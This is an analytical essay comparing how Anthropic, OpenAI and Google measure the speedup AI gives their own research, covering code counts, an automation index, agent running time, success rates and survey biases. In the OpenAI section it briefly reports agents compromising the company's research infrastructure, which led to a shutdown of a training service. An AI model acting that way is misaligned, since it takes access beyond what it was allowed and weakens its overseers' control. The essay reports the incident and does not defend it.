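All of this assumes that a line of code is worth what it was before 2025. But AI may use more lines to do the same thing. Kwa went back to METR's first trial and looked at the ten developers who had finished tasks both with and without AI. Their pull requests added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI (95% interval), and he takes 1.83x as a rough central estimate. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy as before, the real increase is

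8 / 1.83 ≈ 4.4x

and the model with two kinds of code gives an uplift of 1.84x to 2.08x. METR's paper on the trial had measured the increase differently, as 47% more lines per hour of forecast work. That would leave 5.4x as much code, or an uplift of 2.3x in the simplest model. Both estimates come from a few developers using models from early 2025, so neither is a good guide to Anthropic's code in 2026.

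Kwa doubts that wordiness inflates the count by more than about 2x. AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, when output was 2.5 times the old level, and he has heard that newer models are not much wordier. Most of the later rise from 2.5x to 8x should therefore come from additional code rather than wordiness. He concedes that people who produce code very quickly may stop reading it, which could make it more bloated.

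Some of the additional code may serve new purposes that hardly matter. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. His models already allow for extra code being worth less than the code people wrote before, but not for people writing code that isn't worth their time. He tries to put a lower bound on the value of this extra work. Most people get less than a 25x speedup on such tasks, so an hour of this work by hand should be worth at least 1/25 as much as an hour on core code, or they would not bother.

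Kwa's method infers the value of code from how much time researchers spend on it, so that argument fails if they spend the time for other reasons. They may spend more because coding with AI is enjoyable, convenient or company policy. Developers in METR's first trial kept using AI even though it slowed them down. Kwa expects this problem to grow as AI makes coding faster, whereas wordy code should inflate the count by a fairly constant factor.

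Kwa still thinks the uplift from coding agents alone is probably above 2x, and his central estimate is about 2.5x. He says that this is his own opinion, that others at METR disagree, and that only Claude has checked the math. Nate Rush, who co-led the first trial, agrees that 2x is plausible for a single researcher but objects to drawing so much from one measure. He is also more concerned than Kwa about whom Anthropic counts as a contributor. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Rush estimates that Anthropic is producing around 2.5 times as much real code. In the simplest model, that implies an uplift of about 1.6x, close to Greenblatt's guess of 1.55x.

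Rush's objection seems right. The calculation shows that 8x as much code is hard to reconcile with almost no uplift, but whether the uplift is 1.6x or 2.8x depends on how valuable the code is, which a line count doesn't measure.

The estimate could also be too low, because Kwa assumes that AI speeds up only coding. If it made other work 1.3 times as fast, the simplest model would give 3.22x instead of 2.83x. *When AI builds itself* has some evidence on whether AI helps with other work. Anthropic took 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better than the researcher's in 51% of cases and Mythos Preview's in 64%.

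Anthropic had chosen these moments because the researcher did badly. In 127 other moments where the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. AI advice may help people avoid some wasted effort, but the test doesn't measure how much time they would save, or whether they would recognise a bad choice in time to ask for advice.

Anthropic also has each new model speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code was and doesn't carry over to real training. The results show fast improvement at a task with a clear goal and an automatic check, but they don't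 measure how much faster Anthropic's staff work.

### The R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presented another measure, the R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude carries out. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, which had divided the work of a frontier AI company into more than sixty tasks and rated, from 0 to 5, how far current AI automates each one.

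The scale's levels run from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, at which AI works without people. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, explains the two levels that matter most for Anthropic's results:

- At AL3, AI "collaborates", which means that it does large chunks of the work under close human direction.
- At AL4, AI "leads". It can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

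By August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. None was at AL5, which would require AI to notice a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy the solution, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks found in internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. The company sorted the tasks into 542 categories at several levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest. Claude then investigated how people do each kind of task and how much AI contributes, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level of automation.

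Anthropic's models therefore rate their own contribution. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that this is risky and that there is no standard method. If copies of Claude all tend to overrate Claude's work, using a separate copy as the grader won't correct the bias. Work records could also mislead the models, since a message announcing that an agent has finished an analysis is easier to find than a record of the time someone spent repairing it. People who know the work could rate a random sample of the tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor measures like this one.

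The underlying change may also have been more gradual than the jump from under 1% to 26%, because a task counts only once it reaches AL4. If AI was already doing most of the work on many tasks in February but still needed close direction, a modest improvement could have raised them all to AL4 within months.

Even a perfectly accurate index would not give a speedup, because it doesn't record how long the work takes. Suppose a team has 100 hours of work by hand, and AI leads tasks that make up 26 of those hours. The team's speedup depends on what happens to people's time:

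| Time people spend supervising the AI-led tasks | Time for the other tasks | Total | Speedup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 hours | 74 hours (no AI benefit) | 74 hours | 1.35x |
| 13 hours | 74 hours (no AI benefit) | 87 hours | 1.15x |
| 30 hours | 74 hours (no AI benefit) | 104 hours | 0.96x |
| 13 hours | 37 hours (twice as fast with AI) | 50 hours | 2x |

Claude leads 26% of the work in every row. In the third row, people spend longer checking and correcting its work than they would have doing it themselves. The last row is probably closest to Anthropic's situation, because Claude also takes part in most of the work it doesn't lead, but the index isn't enough to confirm that.

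Task substitution affects the index too. The list of tasks comes from July 2026, so minor analyses that researchers would once have skipped can raise the share of work that Claude leads while adding little to the research. The number of AI agents in use can also rise without adding much to the research. According to Raj, roughly 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any given time in August, but this figure measures how much AI the company runs rather than how much it benefits.

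### Estimates of the overall pace

Anthropic discusses the overall pace of AI progress in its system cards and risk reports. In the April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, which Kwa quotes, the company described the acceleration as "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling". It saw the gain mostly in carrying out engineering work and less in research judgement.

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version put the central estimate just below 2. In that version, Anthropic called it plausible that the overall factor was above 2, though it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR used figures from the private version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97x. "Less than 2" is accurate for 1.97,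 but readers of the public report could not have known how close the figure was to 2. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

Anthropic's next estimates were no higher. The September card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speedup of at least 1.5x, according to Zvi, and the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7x. Infobae explains that METR's 1.9x is higher than the Haiku figure because it includes new models that Anthropic had not released. These figures don't conflict, because "at least 1.5x" is only a minimum, and they don't show that the pace fell after August.

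Anthropic did not report a sustained doubling in any system card up to the one for Mythos 5.2 on November 9, and on November 2 it wrote in its share prospectus that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. In a November 10 filing, it declared the threshold met on the basis of future models. Zinner points out that Anthropic didn't identify those models in the filing or say how much acceleration it expects from them.

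Benchmark scores also show an acceleration late, because they rise only after the research behind a model is complete. Anthropic admitted in its November 2 filing that it had in the past recognised a significant acceleration only afterwards. METR adds that the benchmark index may exaggerate how much models improve in general, because it covers tasks that are easy to check. METR also says that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look like a larger acceleration.

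### How 8x, 4x and less than 2x fit together

The code count and the estimates of overall pace can both be right. Kwa's adjustment for wordiness reduces the increase in code from 8x to 4.4x. If coding was half of a researcher's work, 4.4x as much code means about 2.1x as much research labor in the simplest model. Greenblatt's conversion, which accounts for the part of progress that comes from computing power, then gives an overall pace of about 1.3x the original. Without the adjustment for wordiness, research labor rises to 2.83x and the overall pace to about 1.5x. Both results are consistent with Anthropic's statement in April that its overall pace was well short of doubling.

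Kwa expects the pace to double at an uplift of around 3.5x, lower than the 5.3x from Greenblatt's full conversion, because he leaves out the share of progress that comes from larger training runs. He finds even a pace below 2x alarming. Anthropic's threshold doesn't count progress from additional computing power, and he says computing power is tripling every year. He calculates that if researcher uplift reached 3.5x while computing power grew eightfold, research would go about five times as fast, and AI's contribution would have only just reached 2x.

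The staff's 4x is harder to fit in. Anthropic writes that the rise in lines of code lines up with people's impressions of large productivity gains, but the numbers don't support each other as well as that suggests. When it polled staff in March, code output for the quarter was 5.8x. In the simplest model, half of the work being 5.8 times as productive gives an uplift of 2.4x. To reach 4x, AI would also have to multiply the other half of the work by 2.8:

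(5.8 × 2.8)^0.5 ≈ 4

If the code was 1.83 times as wordy as before, the other half would have to be five times as productive. That is a lot to expect of planning, meetings and waiting for experiments. Respondents may have been thinking mainly of coding or, as Anthropic suspects, may have overestimated. A record of how they divided their time, before AI and in March, would help distinguish these explanations.

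The pace figures also have different baselines. Anthropic's 8x compares 2026 with years in which AI wrote little of its code, while METR's 1.9x starts from a period in which staff already used AI. METR's figure also includes gains from other causes. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, as METR estimates, AI alone would have raised the pace about 1.7x. That excludes whatever AI had contributed by October 2025, so AI's total effect on the pace could be larger than 1.7x even if all the estimates are correct.

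## Usage figures from OpenAI and Google

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was running its coding agents for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labor. This ratio measures how much the company uses AI, but not how much faster its research goes. Data on how often the agents succeed come closer to measuring a speedup, though people disagree about how much success rates have improved. Google's best-known figure is the share of new code it attributes to AI, which was 75% in April 2026 but has no fixed relation to speed.

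### What OpenAI counted

OpenAI published its figures on September 6 in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work Hours* adds the approximate rise in code, and Finance.ua's *OpenAI раскрыла, сколько ее исследователи тратят на ИИ-агентов для программирования* adds the fall in requests for help.

| Figure | Value | What it measures |
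| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent running time per human workday | 3.1 workdays in mid-August, less than 1 before June | Input |
| Median researcher's agent use per day | More than $600 | Input |
| Agent use per day at the 90th percentile | More than $7,000 | Input |
| Agents' tokens, by type of research work | Up in every category from January to August | Input |
| Code per active contributor | Several times the level before 2025 | Activity |
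| Experiments per active experimenter | Highest in August since tracking began in January 2025 | Activity |
| Posts in an internal help channel | Down by more than half since January | Activity |
| Agents' success on researchers' tasks | Generally up from January to July | Result of single tasks |

"Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. OpenAI calculates the dollar amounts from the prices it charges outside developers, so these amounts do not measure what the agents cost the company.

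Use is very uneven. If a tenth of researchers use more than $7,000 a day and the next 40% at least $600, the average across everyone must be above $940, even if the other half use nothing. The organisation's total therefore depends heavily on a minority of researchers and is a poor guide to a typical researcher's daily use.

The median was still $162 a day in July, according to Finance.ua, so it almost quadrupled in about a month. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) guesses that staff had gained access to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. If the new model cost more per token, spending would have risen faster than the amount of text the agents produced.

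### Why 3.1 agent-workdays is not a 3.1x speedup

An agent-workday is eight hours of running time. Jungco (2026) points out in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that the ratio therefore means 24.8 hours of running time per eight-hour human workday, added up across all the agents running at once. Four agents running for a little over six hours each would reach this total. It includes the time of subagents, which other agents launch to handle parts of a task.

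An hour of running time can replace a day of human work or none at all. Suppose half of the agents' time goes into attempts that someone later discards, and people spend a fifth of their day instructing agents and checking their work. If each useful agent-hour replaces 20 minutes of human work, the day's total in human workdays is

1 − 0.2 + 3.1 × 0.5 × 1/3 ≈ 1.3

If each useful agent-hour replaces two hours of human work, the total is

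1 − 0.2 + 3.1 × 0.5 × 2 = 3.9

The same ratio is compatible with a speedup of 1.3x or 3.9x. It can also fall when models get faster, because a model that does the same work in half the time halves the number of agent-workdays. If every agent-workday replaced a human one and needed no supervision, the total would be 4.1 workdays, since the people are working too.

Some press coverage overstated what the ratio shows. Kahn's (2026) *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* opens by claiming that agents produce more than three days of "research output" for each day people work. The Free Press Journal writes that output for the typical research employee has risen 124-fold since December. This figure almost certainly counts tokens. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* had earlier reported that the median research user's output tokens rose 56-fold between November 2025 and June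 2026.

OpenAI repeated the 3.1 ratio in *The work now within reach*, an essay about AI in business, as an example of how more work becomes worth doing when models improve. This task substitution is another reason not to read the ratio as a speedup.

### Experiments, tokens and requests for help

More experiments per person could mean that AI has made experiments easier to set up, but OpenAI's computing power has also grown a great deal since 2025. If the company doubles its chips and experiments stay the same size, researchers can run twice as many without any help from AI. OpenAI notes that the count rose along with the use of Codex, but this is weak evidence that Codex caused the rise, because almost anything that grew during 2026 would show the same correlation. The two causes may also depend on each other, since extra chips are of little use until someone has written experiments to run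 on them.

OpenAI could separate them by publishing the number of experiments per unit of computing power and the size of those experiments. Size matters especially for the August record. On July 20 the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On August 7 it restricted work on Astra further. In the following week, the computing power that its reinforcement learning teams allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59%, but increases for other models offset about 85% of the drop. If researchers moved to smaller models, they would have been able to run more experiments on the same chips.

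OpenAI sorted its agents' tokens using the task list in Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026), which divides research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January the agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. All categories had grown by August, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs, though high-level planning remained minimal.

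Tokens measure how much an agent writes. A decision to abandon a project may take one sentence and save months, while a set of tests can run to thousands of lines. The small share of tokens used for planning is therefore poor evidence of how much AI influences plans. Epoch AI also warns that its list describes how people do research now and would miss progress that future systems make in a quite different way.

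The help channel is where researchers ask other teams for technical support. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that has taken over the questions, and one team has stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting. Agents probably answer many of these questions, which saves time for the people who used to answer them. But better infrastructure would also reduce the number of posts, and that number doesn't show how long a researcher now takes to solve a problem.

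OpenAI does not expect overall progress to keep up with these figures, because computing power and the tasks that AI can't do may hold it back. The company still considers the data consistent with the impression of many of its staff that agents meaningfully accelerate research.

### How often the agents succeed

Success rates are better evidence of results than running time is. OpenAI randomly sampled 2% of conversations between January and July. It used an AI classifier to assess whether the agent had completed the task and to estimate how long a person would have needed. It then excluded cases with uncertain outcomes.

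Excluding uncertain outcomes could change the success rate a lot. If 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 20 fail and 40 are uncertain, the published rate is 40 out of 60, or 67%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. Uncertain outcomes are probably more common in open-ended work, such as judging whether an idea is promising, so the published rates may mainly describe tasks with a clear end.

People also intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours over the last six months of data. An intervention could be a one-line correction or an afternoon of debugging. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can handle well-defined tasks of up to a few days under human direction. The interventions are consistent with that claim, but they make it more modest than it sounds.

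In its November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI estimates how often agents succeed on their own. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

These rates can be turned into a rough speedup with an assumption about supervision. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, a person spends half an hour instructing the agent and checking the result, and after a failure has to do the whole task by hand. With a success rate p, the average time in hours is

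0.5 + (1 − p) × 3

At the March success rate of 23%, this comes to 2.81 hours, a speedup of 1.07x. At the October rate of 46%, it comes to 2.12 hours, a speedup of 1.42x. If instructing and checking take a full hour, the person is slower with AI at the March rate (0.91x) and slightly faster at the October rate (1.15x). Failed attempts often leave something usable, so the real gain may be larger. But we can't convert an increase in the success rate to a speedup without knowing how much time people spend supervising, which OpenAI's success rates don't measure.

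Agents' success rates varied widely by type of task. They succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them and 25% that involved writing code to run and serve models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments in which models are trained or tested.

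These differences make the trend hard to interpret, as OpenAI acknowledges, because researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If agents succeeded on 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks all year, and monitoring grew from a fifth of these tasks to half, the overall rate would rise from 36% to 52% with no improvement in the models. By August, agent use had grown notably in areas including monitoring and technical help. Researchers may also delegate harder tasks as they come to trust the agents, in which case the published rates would understate the improvement.

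### Fifteen minutes at 80% success

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam drew a much more modest conclusion from the September data. He found that agents completed tasks of about 15 minutes without help 80% of the time. July's results were similar to the average for January to July, so he saw little sign of progress. Even on tasks of under 15 minutes, agents succeeded on their own only 86% of the time. On METR's benchmark, Anthropic's Mythos Preview had an 80% success rate on tasks of about three hours.

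Naam and OpenAI can both be right about the trend. The task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time depends almost entirely on very short tasks, so it can barely change even when success on longer tasks doubles. In October, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, so a 50% threshold would probably give a length of around two hours, much longer than in March. Which threshold matters depends on the use. Naam is concerned with systems that carry out hundreds of steps unsupervised, which need a very high success rate at each step, but a researcher who checks every result can benefit from an agent that fails half the time.

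A high threshold is also sensitive to failures unrelated to the model's ability. If one request in ten is too vague to carry out, the success rate can't exceed 90% however good the model is. Naam adjusts for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faulty tools in his November follow-up, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, and arrives at about 16 minutes for OpenAI. He now finds growth from June to October, though far slower than benchmark-based forecasts. The difference between the 16 minutes and his earlier 15 doesn't measure that growth, because OpenAI had changed its method and he had added the adjustment.

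His comparison with benchmarks is less reliable than the trend, as he partly concedes. The tasks differ, and METR measures a task's length by how long a generally skilled programmer would take, but someone who knows the code well can be up to ten times as fast.

### OpenAI's newer figures and staff surveys

By October OpenAI's agents were running for 5.7 workdays per researcher per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). The August figure of 3.1 was per day of human labor. If researchers work five eight-hour days a week, the October figure becomes

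5.7 × 7 / 5 ≈ 8.0

agent-workdays per human workday. On that basis running time had grown about 2.6-fold in two months, rather than the 1.8-fold that a direct comparison suggests. Median daily use had reached $2,400, and TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* puts the 90th percentile at $23,000, up from $11,000 in September.

The models improved much less dramatically. OpenAI's frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since late 2024. If the two versions of the index are comparable, OpenAI's pace is about 17% faster. However, most of the period OpenAI measured came before the surge in agent use, and benchmark scores reflect an acceleration only after a delay.

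OpenAI has also surveyed its staff. The median of 101 respondents would trade 40% of headcount for frontier coding agents. Taken literally, this means that 60 people with the agents are worth 100 without them, a parallel labor acceleration of 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7x. Respondents may have imagined falling back on older agents rather than none, which would make the full effect of AI larger. In a smaller poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. This poll measured preference, so it can't be used to calculate an acceleration multiple.

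Interviews with researchers suggest that agents still contribute more to carrying out ideas than to coming up with them. Pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas they identified for GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, and one said his main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. OpenAI does not appear to have tested this with a randomized trial.

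### Google's share of AI-written code

Google attributed 25% of its new code to AI in October 2024, 50% in fall 2025 and 75% in April 2026. A company can measure this share in several ways, such as dividing the characters that engineers accept from AI by all the characters they enter in their editors, or tracing the lines in merged changes back to an agent. If an engineer accepts 100 suggested lines and rewrites 60, the first method may count all 100 as AI-written and the second only 40. The share also depends on which code is counted, as it did for Anthropic.

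Even a perfectly counted share leaves total output open. An engineer who used to write 100 lines a week could reach each of Google's figures in very different ways:

| Share written by AI | Total lines if the engineer still writes 100 by hand | Lines by hand if the total stays at 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 133 | 75 |
| 50% | 200 | 50 |
| 75% | 400 | 25 |

The time saved is just as uncertain. Suppose an engineer's total output stays the same. If AI does three quarters of the typing, which used to take a tenth of the week, the engineer saves 7.5% of the week, a speedup of 1.08x. If AI instead does three quarters of all coding work, including design and testing, and that work used to take half the week, the speedup is 1.6x before counting time for review. The 25% share in October 2024 therefore can't be compared with the 21% time saving in Google's trial that summer, because it measures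 text rather than time.

Google has since released a chart of its agents' success rates in its announcement of the model Gemini 4 Argon. Naam calculates from the chart that the agents complete tasks of about nine minutes 80% of the time. The chart covers a single period, so it can't show whether the agents are improving. It is unclear whether Google has asked its researchers how much AI speeds them up.

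## Why figures from different methods cannot be compared across companies

Anthropic's best-known figure is the 4x from its staff poll, OpenAI's is 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and Google's is the 75% of new code that it attributes to AI. These numbers can't be used to rank the companies because each measures something different. The table compares them with the main trials, surveys and log studies, and its last column gives the likely error from reading each figure as a general speedup from AI.

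| Case and figure | Who or what it covers | What it counts | No-AI baseline | Level | Likely error if read as a speedup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google trial, 2024: 21% less time | 96 engineers, one set task | Minutes to finish | Randomly chosen engineers without AI | Task | Unclear, since one task represents all work |
| Microsoft, Accenture and a third company: 26% more pull requests | 4,867 developers | Pull requests per week | Randomly chosen developers without an invitation | A person's coding output | Too high if AI leads people to submit minor changes |
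| METR trial, early 2025: 19% more time | 16 developers, 246 tasks | Time per task | The same developers' tasks without AI | Task | Probably too low for new or unfamiliar code |
| METR trial, late 2025: 18% less time (returning developers), 4% less (new ones) | 57 developers, over 800 tasks | Time per task | The same developers' tasks without AI | Task | Probably too low, since developers withheld tasks |
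| Anthropic poll, March 2026: 4x | 130 staff in research teams | Their own estimates of output | Respondents' imagination | Person | Probably too high |
| METR survey, early 2026: 1.4x to 2x | 349 technical workers | Their own estimates of value | Respondents' imagination | Person | Probably too high |
| Software company, April 2026: 1.46x | 802 developers | Pull requests per month | Coworkers who had not adopted AI | A person's coding output | Too high for most other companies |
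| Anthropic code count, second quarter of 2026: 8x | Anyone who wrote code there in the past year | Lines merged per day | The company's output before 2025 | A person's coding output | Too high |
| Anthropic index, August 2026: 26% | Tasks in internal records | Share of work that Claude leads | None | Company | Not a speedup |
| OpenAI, August 2026: 3.1 | Research organisation | Agents' running time per human workday | None | Company | Not a speedup |
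| Google, April 2026: 75% | New code | Share attributed to AI | None | Company | Not a speedup |
| METR on Anthropic, autumn 2026: 1.9x | Anthropic's models | Rate at which benchmark scores rise | None; compares with a period when staff already used AI | Overall pace | Unclear, with possible errors in both directions |

Measuring a speedup requires comparing work done with AI to work done without it. OpenAI's 3.1 and Google's 75% are not based on such a comparison, so neither figure is a speedup, however accurate it is.

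### Different quantities

Under careless assumptions, all three headline figures are about 4x. Anthropic's staff reported 4x. If AI writes 75% of Google's code and engineers still write as much by hand as they did before AI, total code output is four times what it was. If each agent-workday at OpenAI replaces a human workday and needs no supervision, 3.1 agent-workdays plus the researcher's own day equal 4.1 human workdays.

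This agreement is meaningless. The assumptions behind it are doubtful, because engineers who hand over most of their coding probably write less by hand, and agents need supervision and often fail. Even if the assumptions were true, the results would measure different things: four times the output on existing projects, four times the code, and 4.1 days of labor.

Figures with the same name can also count different things. Anthropic's estimates of Claude's share of its code range from just over 80% to 90% or more, depending on whether they include scripts and experimental code. That difference of about ten points is larger than the gap between Anthropic's 80% and Google's 75%, so we can't tell from the two shares which company relies more on AI for its code.

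Measures of agent activity are no easier to compare. Anthropic had roughly 30,000 agents at work on its most-used internal platform at any given time in August. Over 24 hours, that comes to

30,000 × 24 / 8 = 90,000

agent-workdays. To compare this with OpenAI's 3.1 for the same month, one would have to know how many people use the platform. With 3,000 people working that day, the ratio would be 30, and with 10,000 it would be 9. The companies would also have to agree on whether an agent counts as running while it waits for an experiment to finish.

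Even two measures of coding can imply quite different overall uplifts for a researcher. Kwa (2026) prefers to estimate overall uplift from the amount of code rather than the speed of coding. The table shows why, using his formula for different values of σ, the elasticity of substitution between code and other work, and assuming researchers spent half their time coding before AI.

| σ | Overall uplift if researchers produce 8x as much code | Overall uplift if they code 8x as fast per hour |
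| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2.75x | 2.2x |
| 1 | 2.83x | 2.8x |
| 2 | 2.91x | 4.5x |

The amount of code reflects how much time people choose to spend coding, which in turn depends on how useful they find more code. Hourly coding speed leaves this out, so an estimate of overall uplift based on it depends heavily on σ, which nobody has measured. If one company published "8x" for the amount of code and another published "8x" for hourly coding speed, the second company's overall uplift could be well above or below the first's.

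Trials have this problem too. METR thinks the tasks in its trials probably lay between those developers would choose without AI and those they would choose with it. The measured change in time therefore doesn't quite match the speed uplift on either set of tasks.

### Different biases

Two companies that gain equally from AI can publish very different figures even if both try to measure the same quantity. Suppose AI makes staff at both companies 1.43 times as fast. The first company asks its staff, who overestimate as much as the developers in METR's first trial did. Those developers believed they worked at 1.25 times their normal speed when they really worked at 0.84 times, so their estimate was too high by a factor of about 1.49. The company publishes

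1.43 × 1.49 ≈ 2.1x

The second company runs a trial, and its developers withhold some of the tasks that AI helps with most, as developers did in METR's second trial. The company might publish a speedup of 1.29x. A reader would conclude that the first company gains far more from AI.

The bias of a single method can also change over time. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026), a paper led by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), warns that people may overestimate a tool's benefit while it is new, and underestimate the benefit once they are used to the tool and expect more. The same questionnaire could therefore give too high a result at a company that has just introduced agents and too low a result at one that introduced them a year ago.

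### Different people, tools and dates

Anthropic's 4x comes from research teams that had early access to one of the company's strongest models. OpenAI's 3.1 covers its whole research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. Google's 75% refers to the company's new code, much of which has nothing to do with AI research. The effect of AI also depends on the age of the code. At the software company that set out to double its output, AI raised developers' output much more in new repositories than in old ones.

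The figures also date from different months of a year in which AI use grew very quickly. Anthropic polled its staff in March 2026, Google published its share in April, and OpenAI's ratio is for mid-August. OpenAI says that until June its agents ran for less total time than its people worked, so its ratio in March would have been below 1, compared with 3.1 in mid-August.

A company's figure can depend a lot on whether it reports a quarterly average or the latest week. Anthropic's 8x is an average for the second quarter. Kwa estimates that the figure would exceed 10x by the end of June if growth was exponential, though he calls that extrapolation naive.

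In trials, the gap between people with and without AI varies with the participants' expertise, so Chan and colleagues recommend that researchers report how expert their participants are. The gap also depends on the tasks, since some suit collaboration with AI and others suit an agent working alone.

### Each company chooses what to publish

Outsiders mostly see the measures that companies decide to release. Toner and colleagues give three reasons why these disclosures are patchy: companies have little incentive to spend much on collecting the data, the data they do collect may reveal to competitors how they work, and they may prefer to share information that supports a particular story, for example to attract investment.

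OpenAI has used the 3.1 figure both as research data and in an essay about its business, where it appears shortly after a remark that usage-based pricing lets customers spend more as they find more value. OpenAI sells the use of agents, so a figure that shows heavy use also advertises its product. This doesn't mean that OpenAI chose the measure for that reason, and its original post included several others.

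Selection can exaggerate a result even when every measure is unbiased. Suppose the true uplift at two companies is 2x, and each can estimate it in five independent ways, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 0.5x. The first company chooses its method in advance and gets 2x on average. The second waits for all five results and publishes the highest. The highest of five such results lies on average 1.16 standard deviations above the true value, so the company publishes about

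2 + 1.16 × 0.5 ≈ 2.6x

Companies can also have reasons to choose a low figure. Chan and colleagues point out that a company might understate how much it has automated because it fears government intervention. Readers therefore can't correct for selective publication by assuming all published figures are too high.

Companies also set their own safety thresholds, which may influence what they measure. Chan and colleagues describe OpenAI's "High" threshold for self-improvement as an impact equal to giving each researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Anthropic's threshold concerns a doubling of the pace of progress. Google DeepMind's framework recommends strong security for models that could significantly accelerate AI development. There is no agreed way to convert the effect of giving every researcher an assistant into a change in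 the pace of progress, so these companies could collect good data for their own thresholds and still publish figures that can't be compared.

### How a change of method can look like acceleration

The same problems affect comparisons over time within one company. In METR's survey, the same people, answering at the same time, gave a median of 3x for speed and as little as 1.4x for value. If a company asked the value question one year and the speed question the next, its published uplift could more than double even if nothing else had changed.

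A change in what the logs include can have a similar effect. OpenAI's figures cover most of its researchers' agent use but not all of it, because the tools change so quickly. Suppose the logs capture 80% of agents' running time in one month and 95% a few months later. The ratio of agent-workdays to human workdays then rises by

0.95 / 0.80 − 1 ≈ 19%

even if the agents run for exactly as long as before. Changes in the denominator matter too. When OpenAI moved from human workdays to calendar days between August and October, the growth in running time looked smaller than it was.

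A company can protect its trend by using the old and new methods together for at least one period. Suppose the old question gives 1.5x in January and 1.8x in July. The new question gives 3x in July and 3.6x the following January. Putting the first and last results together suggests that uplift rose 2.4-fold in a year, from 1.5x to 3.6x. Linking the two series in July gives a much smaller increase:

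(1.8 / 1.5) × (3.6 / 3) = 1.44

Statisticians link price indices in much the same way when the basket of goods changes. The link works only if each question is about as biased at the end of its series as at the start.

### Could a correction factor help?

If researchers knew how much people exaggerate in surveys, they could correct a survey's figure and compare it with a trial's. The obvious source for this correction is METR's first trial, in which participants thought AI had reduced the time they took by 20%, when it had increased it by 19%. Researchers could apply that gap to Anthropic's 4x in at least two ways, which give very different answers.

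A 4x speedup means that work takes 25% of the time it would take without AI. One method is to multiply this by the ratio of actual to perceived time in METR's trial:

0.25 × (1.19 / 0.80) ≈ 0.37

Work would then take 37% of the original time, a speedup of about 2.7x. The other method is to add the gap in percentage points. A 4x speedup is a 75% reduction in time, and the gap between −20% and +19% is 39 points:

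−75% + 39 points = −36%

Work would then take 64% of the original time, a speedup of about 1.6x.

The two methods agree for the trial itself but diverge for larger claims:

| Reported speedup | Corrected by the ratio | Corrected by percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.25x | 0.84x | 0.84x |
| 2x | 1.3x | 1.1x |
| 4x | 2.7x | 1.6x |
| 12x | 8.1x | 2.1x |

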